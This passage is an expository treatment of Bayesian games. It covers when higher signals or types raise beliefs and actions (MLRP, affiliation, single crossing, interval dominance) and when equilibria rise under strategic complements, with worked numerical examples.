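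Normal and Cauchy noise lead to very different beliefs after extreme signals. Suppose the opponent's type is 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the noise is standard normal, a signal of 1.6 raises the chance of type 1 to 0.75, and a signal of 10 makes it almost certain. With Cauchy noise, a signal of 1.6 raises the chance to 0.72, but a signal of 10 raises it to only 0.55 and a signal of 100 to 0.505. Under heavy-tailed noise, an extreme signal is about as likely to come from the weaker type as from the stronger one, so it is weaker evidence of a strong opponent than a moderately high signal.

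Signals can also be things with no natural order, such as satellite photographs or financial reports. Milgrom shows that if any two signals are either equivalent or one is more favourable than the other, a single number can replace each signal without losing any information about the type. One such number is the expected type given the signal, starting from any prior that leaves some doubt about the type. This number has the strict MLRP.

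Sometimes a player learns only a range, for instance that her opponent scored at least 60. Milgrom proves that if scores have the strict MLRP, raising either end of the range makes the news more favourable. "At least 60" is better news than "at least 50", and "between 50 and 80" is better than "between 50 and 70". Her belief after learning a range is an average of the beliefs she would hold after learning each score in it. Raising the top of the range adds higher scores to that average, and raising the bottom removes lower ones.

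### Starting from a higher prior

If two players see the same signal, the one whose prior is higher in the likelihood ratio order also has the higher posterior, even without the MLRP. If that player sees a higher signal than the other, the MLRP ensures that their posterior is still higher.

Dominance between the priors is not enough, even when the signals have the MLRP. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, give a counterexample whose priors also work with the first test here. Let the priors over types 1, 2 and 3 be

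$$q=(0,\,2/3,\,1/3)\quad\text{and}\quad p=(2/3,\,0,\,1/3).$$

Prior $q$ dominates $p$, but after a pass the chance of type 3 is 0.44 under $q$ and 0.67 under $p$, because a pass is strong evidence against type 1 and much weaker evidence against type 2. A pass halves the chance that the opponent is not type 3 under $p$, where the alternative is type 1, but cuts that chance by only a sixth under $q$, where the alternative is type 2.

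Kartik and colleagues' main theorem applies when two people's priors are ranked by the likelihood ratio order and the signals have the MLRP. The person with the lower prior then expects the signal, on average, to lower the other's mean type, though not below her own. Suppose Anne has an even prior, with a mean type of 2, and Bob's prior is (0.13, 0.33, 0.53), with a mean of 2.4. If the opponent takes the first test, a pass raises Bob's mean to 2.65 and a fail lowers it to 2. Anne thinks the two results are equally likely, so she expects Bob's mean to be 2.32 after the test. Bob thinks a pass is more likely, and he expects no change on average.

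Without the MLRP, Anne may expect the opposite. In another of their examples, with the types relabelled 1, 2 and 3, the signal reveals only whether the opponent is type 2. Anne's prior is (0.9, 0.1, 0) and Bob's is (0, 0.2, 0.8). Anne is almost sure that the opponent is type 1, the weakest, and so that the signal will rule out type 2. Bob would then be certain that the opponent is type 3. She therefore expects the signal to raise Bob's mean from 2.8 to 2.9.

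### A player's own type as a signal

In many games, a player's only private information is her own type. Whether she can infer anything about her opponents from it depends on how the types came about. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) gives the example of a bidder who finds a painting very beautiful and so has reason to expect that others will admire it too.

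Their condition is affiliation. Let $x$ and $y$ be two profiles of types, one type for each player, and let $f$ be the joint density. As before, $x\wedge y$ takes the lower type for each player and $x\vee y$ the higher. The types are affiliated if

$$f(x\vee y)\,f(x\wedge y)\ \ge\ f(x)\,f(y)\quad\text{for all } x,y.$$

With two players, this is the MLRP inequality with one player's type in place of the signal, so by Milgrom's theorem a player with a higher type has a higher belief about her opponent's type. With more players, Milgrom and Weber show that the expected value of any increasing function of the others' types never falls as a player's own type rises. Her joint belief about their types therefore rises in the sense of dominance.

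Affiliation often arises from a common cause. Suppose two rivals attended the same school, which is good or poor with equal probability. A good school produces types 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), and a poor one with probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Given the school's quality, the types are independent. A type 3 player infers that the school is good with probability 6/7, so her belief about her rival's type is (0.17, 0.30, 0.53). A type 1 player's belief is (0.53, 0.30, 0.17), and a type 2 player learns nothing about the school. In the effort game, if the rival's effort were his type plus 2, a type 3 player would expect an effort of 4.36 and a type 1 player would expect 3.64. When types were independent, both expected 4.

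Milgrom and Weber prove the general result for the mineral rights model, in which firms bid for a tract of land after separately estimating its common value. If the estimates are independent given the true value, the joint density is the product of the prior on the value and one likelihood for each firm. When each likelihood has the MLRP, this product is log-supermodular. Summing over the value, which the firms cannot see, preserves this property, so the estimates are affiliated.

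De Castro (2009) stresses in *Affiliation and Dependence in Economic Models* that, without the MLRP, independence given a common cause does not guarantee affiliation. He notes that when each type is a common value plus independent noise, the types are affiliated if and only if the noise has a log-concave density. Under Cauchy noise, whose density is not log-concave, a player with an extremely high type attributes it to noise and may expect a weaker opponent than a player with a moderately high type does.

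### Types that are unrelated or pull apart

Independent types, which tell a player nothing about her opponents, satisfy the affiliation inequality with equality.

Types can also be negatively related. If two teams recruit from the same small pool of talent, a strong player who joins one team is lost to the other. De Castro considers two players who can each be weak or strong. The two cases in which their types match each have probability $\varepsilon$, and the two in which they differ each have probability $1/2-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon=0.1$, a strong player thinks her opponent is strong with probability 0.2, and a weak player thinks so with probability 0.8. A higher type therefore expects a weaker opponent, which reverses the first step in the chain from signal to action.

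De Castro uses this example to argue that symmetry between players does not guarantee a common cause like the one in the school example. The idea that it does comes from a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which applies to infinite sequences of variables, not to a game with two players. If, given some common cause, both players were independently strong with the same probability $Q$, their types would match with probability $Q^2+(1-Q)^2$, which is never less than 1/2. In the example they match with probability $2\varepsilon$, so no such common cause can exist when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/4.

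Public news can also create a negative relation between types that started out independent. Suppose each of two players is strong with probability 1/2, and both learn that at least one of them is strong. A weak player now knows that her opponent is strong, while a strong player still thinks her opponent is strong with probability 1/2. Milgrom and Weber's general definition of affiliation requires high types to remain positively associated after any news that preserves Karlin and Rinott's order, but the news that at least one player is strong does not preserve it.

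### Rising beliefs without affiliation

Affiliation is sufficient for higher types to expect stronger opponents, but it is not necessary. Suppose a league tends to match equals. Whatever a player's type, her opponent has the same type with probability 1/2 and each of the other two types with probability 1/4:

| Player's own type | Chance of type 1 | Chance of type 2 | Chance of type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
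| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Each row dominates the one above it, so beliefs rise with the player's type. But the types are not affiliated, because a type 1 player considers opponents of types 2 and 3 equally likely, while a type 2 player considers type 3 only half as likely as type 2. If both players learned that their opponent is not type 1, the type 1 player would expect a stronger opponent than the type 2 player would.

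De Castro ranks seven notions of positive dependence between two variables, each strictly stronger than the next. Affiliation comes first, beliefs that rise by dominance come third, and positive correlation comes last. Positive correlation alone does not make beliefs rise with type. Suppose each player's strength is the sum of a shared component, which is 0 or 1, and a private component, which is 0 or 2, with all combinations equally likely. The players' strengths are positively correlated. But a player of strength 1 knows that the shared component is 1, so her opponent's strength is 1 or 3. A player of strength 2 knows that the shared component is 0, so she expects a weaker opponent, whose strength is 0 or 2.

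In this example, each component is affiliated across the players, but the sums are not. De Castro warns that this can happen whenever a type combines several pieces of information. Milgrom and Weber acknowledge that describing a bidder's information by one number is a substantive assumption, because that number has to summarise both what she knows about the object and what she knows about the other bidders' signals.

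De Castro also proves that affiliated densities are rare among continuous densities, in the sense that arbitrarily close to any affiliated density there is one that is not affiliated. The proof allows tiny local ripples in the density, which hardly change anyone's expectations, so the result is a weaker objection to assuming affiliation than it sounds. With finitely many types, a distribution that satisfies the inequalities strictly, such as the one in the school example, still satisfies them after any small enough change. In practice, it matters more whether the types in an application have a structure that produces affiliation, such as a common cause with well-behaved noise.

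Some results need only the weaker condition. In *Monotone Equilibria in Bayesian Games of Strategic Complementarities*, Vives and Van Zandt assume that beliefs rise with type in the sense of stochastic dominance, and they mention affiliation only as an example of when this happens. Vives and Vravosinos add that each player's beliefs must rise with her own type, but the players need not share a common prior.

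## When does a higher belief raise a player's own best action?

Suppose a player forms a higher belief about her opponent's type while his strategy stays the same. To find her new best action, she has to work out what the belief implies about his actions, and then what those actions imply for her own.

### From types to actions

Suppose the opponent chooses $\sigma(t)$ when his type is $t$. If $\sigma$ never falls as $t$ rises, then for any action $b$, the types that choose $b$ or higher are all the types above some cutoff. A belief about types that dominates another gives every such group at least as high a probability, so the belief it implies about actions also dominates. The likelihood ratio order carries over too, even if several neighbouring types choose the same action, because the likelihood ratio of a shared action is a weighted average of the ratios of the types that choose it,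 and these averages never fall as the action rises.

If $\sigma$ never rises, the types that choose at least $b$ are those below a cutoff, so a higher belief about the opponent's type implies a lower belief about the opponent's action. If $\sigma$ rises and falls, a higher belief about the type can raise or lower the expected action. Suppose types 1, 2 and 3 choose efforts of 4, 2 and 5, because a middling opponent gives up. A player with belief $p=(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ expects an effort of 4, while one with belief $q=(0.3,\,0.3,\,0.4)$ expects 3.8, even though $q$ dominates $p$.

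Her belief about her opponent's strategy may also change. Van Sloun calls one "choice belief" larger than another if the player expects a higher action from every possible type. Suppose she was sure of facing type 1, and expected an effort of 5 from type 1 and 1 from the other types. She then becomes sure of facing type 2 and expects one unit more from every type. Both beliefs have risen, yet the effort she expects has dropped from 5 to 2. This cannot happen if either the old or the new strategy rises with type. If the old one does, the higher belief about types raises the effort she expects under that strategy, and switching to the new strategy raises it further.

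Her choice depends on what a higher action gains her against each type. For two actions $a<a'$ and a fixed type of her own, let

$$D(t)=u(a',\sigma(t),t)-u(a,\sigma(t),t).$$

The third argument of $u$ allows the opponent's type to affect the player's payoff directly. If it doesn't, $D$ never falls in a game of complements where higher types choose higher actions. It also never falls in a game of substitutes where higher types choose lower ones, because the two reversals cancel out.

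### Increasing differences and dominance

Suppose that $D(t)$ never falls as the opponent's type rises, whichever two actions we compare. This is increasing differences. If $q$ dominates $p$, every function that never falls has at least as high an expectation under $q$, so

$$E_q[D]\ \ge\ E_p[D].$$

A higher action that was worth taking under $p$ is therefore still worth taking under $q$.

It follows that the best action cannot fall. Suppose $a^*$ is best under $p$ and some lower action $b$ is best under $q$. The gain from moving from $b$ to $a^*$ is at least zero under $p$, and hence under $q$, so $a^*$ is also best under $q$. If the gain were strictly positive under $p$, it would also be strictly positive under $q$, and $b$ would not be best there. The two actions therefore tie under both beliefs. When several actions tie for best, both the highest and the lowest of them are at least as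 high under $q$ as under $p$.

The argument comes from Donald Topkis's papers of 1978 and 1979, which Vives and Vravosinos contrast with classic convex analysis. It does not require smooth or concave payoffs, and it holds even when the player can choose only from a few separate actions. A higher belief may then leave her best action unchanged, however. In the effort game, a player of type 2 whose rival plays his type plus 2 would choose 4 under $p$ and 4.05 under $q$, but if she can choose only whole numbers, she chooses 4 under both.

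If $q$ does not dominate $p$, moving from $p$ to $q$ lowers the player's best action for some such payoffs. Without dominance, the probability that the opponent's type is at least $k$ is lower under $q$ than under $p$ for some $k$. Choose $c$ strictly between these two probabilities, and let the gain from taking the high action be $1-c$ if the opponent's type is at least $k$ and $-c$ otherwise. This gain never falls as the opponent's type rises, but the player takes the high action under $p$ and not under $q$.

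### A higher belief that lowers the action

Increasing differences is a demanding assumption. Consider a government that is deciding whether to arm against a neighbour of unknown type. Type 1 never attacks, so weapons against it waste 1. Type 2 attacks only if the weapons provoke it, which costs the government 5. Type 3 attacks in any case, and the weapons then save 4. The gains from arming are

$$D=(-1,\,-5,\,4).$$

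A government that knew the type would arm only against type 3, so its best action never falls as the known type rises. But the gain itself falls between types 1 and 2. Under the two beliefs from before, the expected gains are

$$E_p[D]=-0.4-1.0+1.6=0.2,\qquad E_q[D]=-0.3-1.5+1.6=-0.2.$$

The government arms under $p$ but not under $q$, although $q$ dominates $p$. Moving from $p$ to $q$ shifts a probability of 0.1 from type 1 to type 2. The neighbour is then more dangerous on average, but weapons make this kind of extra danger worse.

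### Single crossing and likelihood ratios

These gains have the weaker property of single crossing, which means that they change sign at most once, from negative to positive, as the type rises. With such payoffs, the best action cannot fall if the new belief is higher in the likelihood ratio order.

To see why, suppose both beliefs give every type a positive chance, and let $r(t)=q(t)/p(t)$, where $q$ now stands for any belief that is higher than $p$ in this order. Let $k^*$ be the lowest type against which the gain is positive. Then

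$$E_q[D]=\sum_t r(t)\,D(t)\,p(t)\ \ge\ r(k^*)\sum_t D(t)\,p(t)=r(k^*)\,E_p[D].$$

The inequality holds for each type because $r(t)$ is at least $r(k^*)$ from $k^*$ upwards, where the gains are positive, and at most $r(k^*)$ below $k^*$, where the gains are zero or negative. A positive expected gain therefore stays positive, and a zero expected gain does not become negative. (If no type gives a positive gain, $E_p[D]$ can be zero only if every gain is zero, and then $E_q[D]$ is zero too.) The earlier argument about best actions used only these two facts, so it applies again.

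In the arming example, the belief $(0.3,\,0.2,\,0.5)$ is higher than $p$ in this order and raises the expected gain from 0.2 to 0.7. The belief $(0.3,\,0.3,\,0.4)$ is not higher in this order, and it puts more weight on the loss against type 2 relative to the benefit against type 3.

The result comes from statistics, where Karlin and Rubin (1956), in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, studied decisions based on data with the MLRP. In 2002, Susan Athey extended the idea to economic problems in which payoffs have single crossing. Combined with Milgrom's theorem on signals, the result implies that if signals have the MLRP, a higher signal leads to an action at least as high.

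The result guarantees the sign of the expected gain but not its size. If the gains from the high action against types 1, 2 and 3 are $(-1,\,5,\,1)$, a player who is sure the opponent is type 2 gains 5 from it, while one who is sure the opponent is type 3 gains only 1.

Orrillo (2026), in *Strictly Speaking*, proves that if the likelihood ratios rise strictly, an expected gain of zero becomes strictly positive under any higher belief, and that for continuous types no weaker condition ensures this for every single-crossing payoff. But the gain may grow slowly at first, because its slope at the crossing can be zero. In a version of one of Orrillo's examples, types $t$ lie between 0 and 2, and belief $y$ has density proportional to $e^{ty^3}$. The high action loses 1 against types up to 1 and gains 1 against the rest. The expected gain is then $\tanh(y^3/2)$, which has zero slope where it changes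 sign at $y=0$ and is only 0.0005 at $y=0.1$.

Theorists have sometimes overlooked this. In a 2005 paper on auctions in which bidders offer securities instead of cash, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz assumed the strict MLRP and inferred a strictly positive slope. Orrillo gives a counterexample within their model. Their main conclusion, about which securities bring the seller more revenue, still holds, but the new proof for first-price auctions needs an additional regularity condition.

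### Which assumptions are necessary?

Athey also showed that neither half of this pair can do with less while the other stays as it is. Bhatt (2025), in *Uncertainty, Single Crossing Property, and Stochastic Choice Data*, restates her two results:

- Higher signals lead to higher actions for every single-crossing payoff only if the signals have the MLRP.
- Higher signals lead to higher actions for every set of signals with the MLRP only if the payoff has single crossing.

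The second result follows from comparing two players who are each sure of their opponent's type. If the high action gains against some type and loses against a higher one, the player who is sure of the lower type takes it and the player who is sure of the higher type does not, even though the second player's belief is higher in the likelihood ratio order.

For the first, Quah and Strulovici (2009), in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, construct a payoff that reverses the choice whenever a likelihood ratio falls somewhere. Suppose $q(k)/p(k)$ is greater than $q(k+1)/p(k+1)$. Let the high action lose 1 against type $k$ and gain $x$ against type $k+1$, with

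$$\frac{p(k)}{p(k+1)}\ <\ x\ <\ \frac{q(k)}{q(k+1)}.$$

Against these two types alone, the player takes the high action under $p$ but not under $q$. If the high action also loses a tiny amount against lower types and gains a tiny amount against higher types, single crossing holds and the other types do not affect the choice. For the beliefs in the arming example, the ratio falls between types 2 and 3, and $x$ must lie between 0.5 and 0.75. With gains of $(-0.05,\,-1,\,0.6)$, the expected gain is 0.02 under $p$ and $-0.075$ under $q$.

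These results concern what we can guarantee without knowing the payoff. For a particular payoff, a belief can fail the likelihood ratio test and still raise the player's best action. For example, the ratios of $(0.2,\,0.3,\,0.5)$ to $p$ are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.25. This belief fails the test because the ratio falls at the last step, but the government's expected gain from arming still rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

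### When the player's own type rises

So far the player's own type has been fixed. When it rises, her gain against each opponent may change even if her belief does not. Ideally, her average gain would cross zero at most once as her type rises. This always holds under increasing differences, because an average of nondecreasing functions is nondecreasing, but it can fail under single crossing.

Suppose a player thinks her opponent is equally likely to be weak or strong. Against a weak opponent, the high action gains her 3 if her own type is low and 1 if it is high. Against a strong one, it loses her 2 whatever her type. Neither gain changes from positive to negative as her type rises, but the average gain falls from 0.5 to $-0.5$, so she takes the high action only when her type is low.

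Quah and Strulovici found the exact condition for avoiding this in 2012, and Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) restate it in *Comparative risk attitude and the aggregation of single-crossing*. Whenever a player loses against one opponent and gains against another, the ratio of the loss to the gain must not grow as her own type rises. In the example it grows from 2/3 to 2. For choices between a sure outcome and a lottery, Curello and colleagues show that this condition and single crossing both hold exactly when higher types are more risk-averse.

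The assumptions become much more restrictive if the player may have to choose between any two lotteries. Kartik, Lee and Rappoport (2019), in *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions*, ask when the difference in expected utility between any two lotteries changes sign at most once as the player's type rises. If there is a lowest and a highest type, every type's utility must be expressible as a weighted average of the utilities of those two, with the weight on the highest type's utility never falling as the type rises. For example, if each type's loss is some power of the distance between the outcome and her favourite outcome, only the squared distance meets the condition.

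### Weakening single crossing

Single crossing compares every pair of actions, but some of these comparisons may be irrelevant. Quah and Strulovici give the example of a firm that chooses when to launch a product while a rival prepares a similar one. Waiting improves the product, but the firm earns less if the rival launches first. The table gives the firm's profit in a small version of this game, in which a firm whose rival has launched first earns less the longer it waits. The rival's type is its launch month, so a higher type is a slower rival.

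| Firm launches in | Rival launches in month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Month 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Month 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Month 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 |

A firm that knew its rival's launch month would launch in the same month, so its best month rises with the rival's type. But single crossing fails, because launching in month 4 instead of month 1 gains 1 against the fastest rival, loses 1 against the middle rival, and gains 7 against the slowest. If months 1 and 4 were the only options, a firm sure of facing the fastest rival would choose month 4, and a firm sure of facing the middle rival would choose month 1. When months 2 and 3 are also available, the comparison between months 1 and 4 never affects which month the firm chooses.

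The interval dominance order of Quah and Strulovici leaves out such comparisons. It compares $a$ with a higher action $a'$ only if, against the lower type, $a'$ is at least as good as every action from $a$ to $a'$. Then $a'$ must also be at least as good as $a$ against the higher type, and strictly better if it was strictly better against the lower type. For well-behaved payoffs, this condition holds exactly when the best action rises with a known type on every interval of actions, meaning every menu that includes all actions between its lowest and highest. Single crossing is needed if the menu can be any set of actions. Athey's second necessity result allows the menu to vary, as Bhatt points out, which is why interval dominance can be enough when the menu is fixed.

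Under interval dominance, as under single crossing, if $q$ is higher than $p$ in the likelihood ratio order, the best action under $q$ is at least as high as under $p$. With finitely many types, Quah and Strulovici's proof goes as follows.

1. Let $a'$ be a best action under $p$, and compare it with a lower action $a$. Let $A_k$ be the sum of $D(t)p(t)$ over types $k$ and above. The sum over all types, $A_1$, is $E_p[D]$, which is not negative.
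2. No other $A_k$ is negative either. If one were, let $\bar a$ be the best action between $a$ and $a'$ against type $k$. By interval dominance, $\bar a$ does at least as well as $a'$ against types up to $k$, and at least as well as $a$ against types from $k$ upwards. Since $a$ beats $a'$ on average over types from $k$ upwards, so does $\bar a$. Over all types, $\bar a$ would then be strictly better than $a'$ under $p$, which contradicts step 1.
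3. Rearranging the sum for $E_q[D]$ gives
$$E_q[D]=r(1)A_1+\sum_{k\ge 2}\,[r(k)-r(k-1)]\,A_k.$$
Since $r$ never falls, every term in the sum is at least zero, so $E_q[D]\ge r(1)E_p[D]\ge 0$.

In the launch game, if the firm's belief about the rival's month is $p=(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$, it expects a payoff of 4.8 from launching in month 3 and 4 from launching in month 4, so it chooses month 3. Under the belief $(0.1,\,0.2,\,0.7)$, which is higher in the likelihood ratio order, it expects 5.7 from month 3 and 5.8 from month 4, so it chooses month 4.

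In some games, an even weaker condition on beliefs suffices. In Quah and Strulovici's original version, a firm that loses the race earns the same however late it launches. If neither firm has launched by the end of a month, waiting is better unless the rival is too likely to launch just then. That likelihood is the hazard rate. A belief with lower hazard rates makes waiting more attractive at every date, so in this game the hazard rate order is enough to ensure that the firm does not launch earlier.

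### Testing single crossing with data

An outside observer usually sees neither payoffs nor private signals. Bhatt studies what single crossing implies when the observer knows only the prior and how often the player takes each action against each type. If payoffs have single crossing and signals have the MLRP, higher types tend to produce higher signals, which lead to higher actions. The actions should therefore also have the MLRP, with higher actions relatively more frequent against higher types. Bhatt proves that such data fit the model if and only if they have this property.

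Suppose a player takes the low, middle and high actions with frequencies $(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ against a weak opponent and $(0.3,\,0.3,\,0.4)$ against a strong one. Her actions against the strong opponent are higher in the sense of dominance, but the data fail the test. With more than two types, a failure does not show which assumption is wrong, because the test checks single crossing and the MLRP jointly. With two types and two actions, the test requires only that the player take the high action more often against the stronger type.

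Lazzati, Quah and Shirai (2025), in *An ordinal approach to the empirical analysis of games*, test for equilibrium play in games where best responses rise, or fall, with the actions of others. Their method does not assume a particular formula for payoffs or a rule for which of several equilibria players reach. But according to Bhatt, the same economists found in 2018 that finite data cannot distinguish single crossing from interval dominance.

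### The trade-off between payoffs and beliefs

The less we assume about payoffs, the more we have to assume about beliefs, because a higher belief has to raise the action for a larger class of payoffs. Stronger conditions on beliefs rank fewer pairs of beliefs, so the last column of the table gives the chance that each condition ranks two random beliefs over five types.

| Gain from a higher action | Condition on beliefs | Chance of a ranking |
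|---|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line with the type | Higher mean | 1 |
| Never falls with the type | First-order stochastic dominance | 2/5 |
| Has single crossing or interval dominance | Likelihood ratio order | 1/60 |

Which assumption is safer depends on what is unknown about the player. If her costs are uncertain, single crossing may fail. In the arming example, if an ally pays the government a subsidy of 2 for buying weapons, the gains become $(1,\,-3,\,6)$, which change sign twice. Single crossing holds under every cost or subsidy added to the high action if and only if the gains never fall.

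If instead her attitude to risk is uncertain, increasing differences is fragile. Suppose two actions pay the following amounts of money.

| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low action | 400 | 64 | 0 |
| High action | 324 | 0 | 49 |

The gains in money, $-76$, $-64$ and 49, rise with the opponent's type. But if the player is risk-averse and her utility is the square root of money, her gains in utility are $-2$, $-8$ and 7. A loss of 64 hurts her more than a loss of 76 because a type 2 opponent leaves her with less to begin with. Her expected gain in utility is 0.4 under $p=(0.4,\,0.2,\,0.4)$ and $-0.2$ under $q=(0.3,\,0.3,\,0.4)$, so the dominating belief again lowers her action. Her attitude to risk does not affect single crossing, which depends only on which action is better against each type, and that is the same for every player who prefers more money to less. An analyst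 who knows neither her costs nor her attitude to risk therefore needs both of the stronger assumptions, that gains in money never fall with the opponent's type and that beliefs are ranked by likelihood ratios.

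## When do all players' equilibrium actions rise?

So far, we have changed a player's belief about her opponent while holding his strategy fixed. In equilibrium he also responds to her, and she responds to his response. With strategic complements, these responses all go in the same direction. Vives and Van Zandt used this in 2007 to prove that when everyone's beliefs rise, the greatest and least equilibria rise too. Every type of every player takes its highest equilibrium action in the greatest equilibrium and its lowest in the least.

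### Three conditions

The theorem applies to games that meet three conditions, which Vives sets out as follows:

1. Actions are strategic complements.
2. Actions complement types. With everyone's actions held fixed, a player's gain from a higher action never falls when her own type or an opponent's type rises.
3. Beliefs rise with type. A higher type's interim belief about the opponents' types dominates a lower type's.

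If an action has several components, such as a price and an advertising budget, raising one component must also never lower the gain from raising another.

Under these conditions, a greatest and a least equilibrium exist, and in both, higher types take actions at least as high as lower types do. If every type's interim belief then moves up in the sense of dominance, no type's action falls in either equilibrium. Dominance is enough because payoffs satisfy increasing differences, not just single crossing.

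The effort game meets all three conditions. The return on a unit of effort is $t_i+a_j/2$, which rises with the rival's effort and with the player's own type. The rival's type doesn't affect this return once his effort is fixed. Types are independent, so every type of a player holds the same belief about the rival's type.

### Repeated best responses

The proof finds the two equilibria by a procedure that can be done by hand. Suppose there are finitely many types and actions. One strategy is higher than another if every type takes at least as high an action under it. When several actions tie for best, each type takes the highest.

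1. Higher strategies by the opponents lead to a higher best response. Whatever types the opponents have, they now take actions at least as high, so the gain from a higher action is at least as large against each of them. Its expected value cannot fall either, so no type's best action falls.
2. The best response to monotone strategies is monotone. A higher type gains at least as much from a higher action against any given opponents, because actions complement types. She also holds a higher belief about them, which cannot lower her best action when stronger opponents take higher actions.
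3. Let every type of every player start at the highest possible action, and then let everyone best respond. No one can go higher, so the new strategies are at most as high as the old ones. By step 1, the best responses to these are lower still, or the same. The strategies keep falling until they stop, and where they stop, everyone is best responding. This is an equilibrium, and by step 2 its strategies are monotone.
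4. No equilibrium is higher. Any equilibrium starts out at or below the highest strategies. By step 1, its actions are also at or below the best responses to those strategies, and so on through every round.

The same procedure gives the least equilibrium if players start from their lowest actions and choose the lowest best response when there is a tie. With a continuum of actions the procedure may never stop, but it converges, and the limit is an equilibrium if payoffs are continuous.

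In the effort game, suppose effort cannot exceed 10. If the rival always chooses 10, the best response is one's own type plus 5. Repeatedly taking the best response to the previous strategy then gives the type plus 3.5, 2.75 and 2.375. Starting from a rival who always chooses 0, the same process gives the type plus 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75. Both sequences converge to the type plus 2, so the greatest and least equilibria coincide and the equilibrium is unique.

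When beliefs rise with type, strategies become steeper. If the two rivals went to the same school, as in the earlier example of affiliated types, the equilibrium efforts of types 1, 2 and 3 are 2.78, 4 and 5.22, compared with 3, 4 and 5 when types are independent. A strong player expects a stronger rival, and therefore expects that rival to exert more effort.

The same procedure also limits play outside equilibrium. If a player knows that her opponents will play no higher than certain strategies, she will play no higher than her best response to those strategies. Milgrom and Roberts showed that the greatest and least equilibria therefore also bound the rationalizable strategies, which are the ones players might choose if they reason only from one another's rationality. Many kinds of learning eventually lead to play within the same bounds. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) has a similar result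 for "cursed" players, who underestimate how much their opponents' actions depend on their types.

### When beliefs rise

Now run the procedure twice from the same starting point, once with the old beliefs and once with the new, higher ones. Let $s_k$ and $s_k'$ be the strategies after $k$ rounds, and let $B$ and $B'$ be the best responses under the old and new beliefs. If $s_k'\ge s_k$, then

$$s_{k+1}'=B'(s_k')\ \ge\ B'(s_k)\ \ge\ B(s_k)=s_{k+1}.$$

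The first inequality holds because higher strategies by the opponents raise best responses. The second holds because $s_k$ is monotone, so a higher belief about types raises the expected gain from a higher action. The new strategies are therefore at least as high as the old ones in every round, and the equilibrium that the new run reaches is at least as high as the old one. This holds whether both runs start from the highest strategies or from the lowest.

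In the effort game, suppose both players' beliefs about each other change from $(1/3,\,1/3,\,1/3)$ to $(0.2,\,0.3,\,0.5)$, and this is common knowledge. The mean type goes from 2 to 2.3. Starting from the old equilibrium, the players respond as follows:

| Round | Effort expected from the rival | Own effort |
|---|---|---|
| Old equilibrium | 4 | type + 2 |
| 1 | 4.3 | type + 2.15 |
| 2 | 4.45 | type + 2.225 |
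| 3 | 4.525 | type + 2.2625 |
| Limit | 4.6 | type + 2.3 |

The first response adds 0.15, and each later round adds half as much as the one before, for a total of 0.30. The higher belief directly causes half of this rise, and each player's expectation that the other will respond causes the rest. In general, if a player raises her effort by $m$ for each unit she expects from her rival, the total rise is the first response divided by $1-m$. With $m=0.9$ instead of 0.5, the first response would be 0.27 and the total 2.7.

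Complementary actions are not enough for this result. Van Zandt (2010), in *Interim Bayesian Nash equilibrium on universal type spaces for supermodular games*, showed that greatest and least equilibria exist in games with complementary actions even when each player's beliefs are part of her type. But higher beliefs can lower both equilibria if actions do not complement types. Suppose stronger types exert less effort because the return on effort is $4-t_i+a_j/2$. With a mean type of 2, each player chooses 6 minus her type. If the mean belief rises to 2.3, each player expects a stronger rival who exerts less effort, and equilibrium effort drops to 5.7 minus her type. The feedback between actions is as strong as before, but it now amplifies a fall in effort.

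Higher actions also do not necessarily make anyone better off. Vives notes that the greatest equilibrium is the best one for every player when spillovers are positive, and the worst when they are negative, as in an arms race. Vives and Van Zandt apply their theorem to games in which players can disclose their types before they act. With positive spillovers, a player wants her opponents to think her type is high, because that raises their actions.

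### Adopting a new technology

In Vives's example, many people each decide whether to adopt a technology. Adopting costs person $i$ an amount $\theta_i$, which only she knows, and brings a benefit of $\beta$ times the share of people who adopt. Costs are normal with mean $\bar\theta$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and any two people's costs have correlation $\rho$, where $0 \le \rho < 1$. A high type is someone with a low cost. Adopting is more attractive when more people adopt and when one's own cost is lower. The costs are also affiliated, so beliefs rise with type, and the game meets the three conditions.

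In the greatest and least equilibria, therefore, people adopt if and only if their cost is at most some threshold $b$. A person whose cost is exactly $b$ must be indifferent, so $b$ must equal $\beta$ times the share of others she expects to have costs below $b$. Given her own cost, another person's cost is normal with mean $\rho b+(1-\rho)\bar\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. This gives the threshold equation

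$$b=\beta\,\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}\;\frac{b-\bar\theta}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The right-hand side rises with $b$. If its slope is always below 1, it can cross the left-hand side only once. The slope is steepest at $b=\bar\theta$, so there is a single solution whenever

$$\frac{\beta}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}}<1.$$

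The greatest and least equilibria then coincide, which rules out every other equilibrium, including any that do not use thresholds.

Take independent costs, $\sigma=1$ and $\beta=1$. The left-hand side of the condition is about 0.40, so the equilibrium is unique. With a mean cost of 0.5, the threshold is 0.50 and half the population adopts. Suppose the mean falls to 0.4 and everyone knows it. If people kept the old threshold, 54% would now adopt. Someone with a cost of 0.54 would then be willing to adopt, which brings in more people, and the rounds converge to a threshold of about 0.57. A person with a cost of 0.55 did not adopt before and does now, although her own cost has not changed. Only her belief about the others has. (The last sentence of Vives's paper gives the opposite sign for the effect of the mean on the threshold, but this contradicts the formula just before it.)

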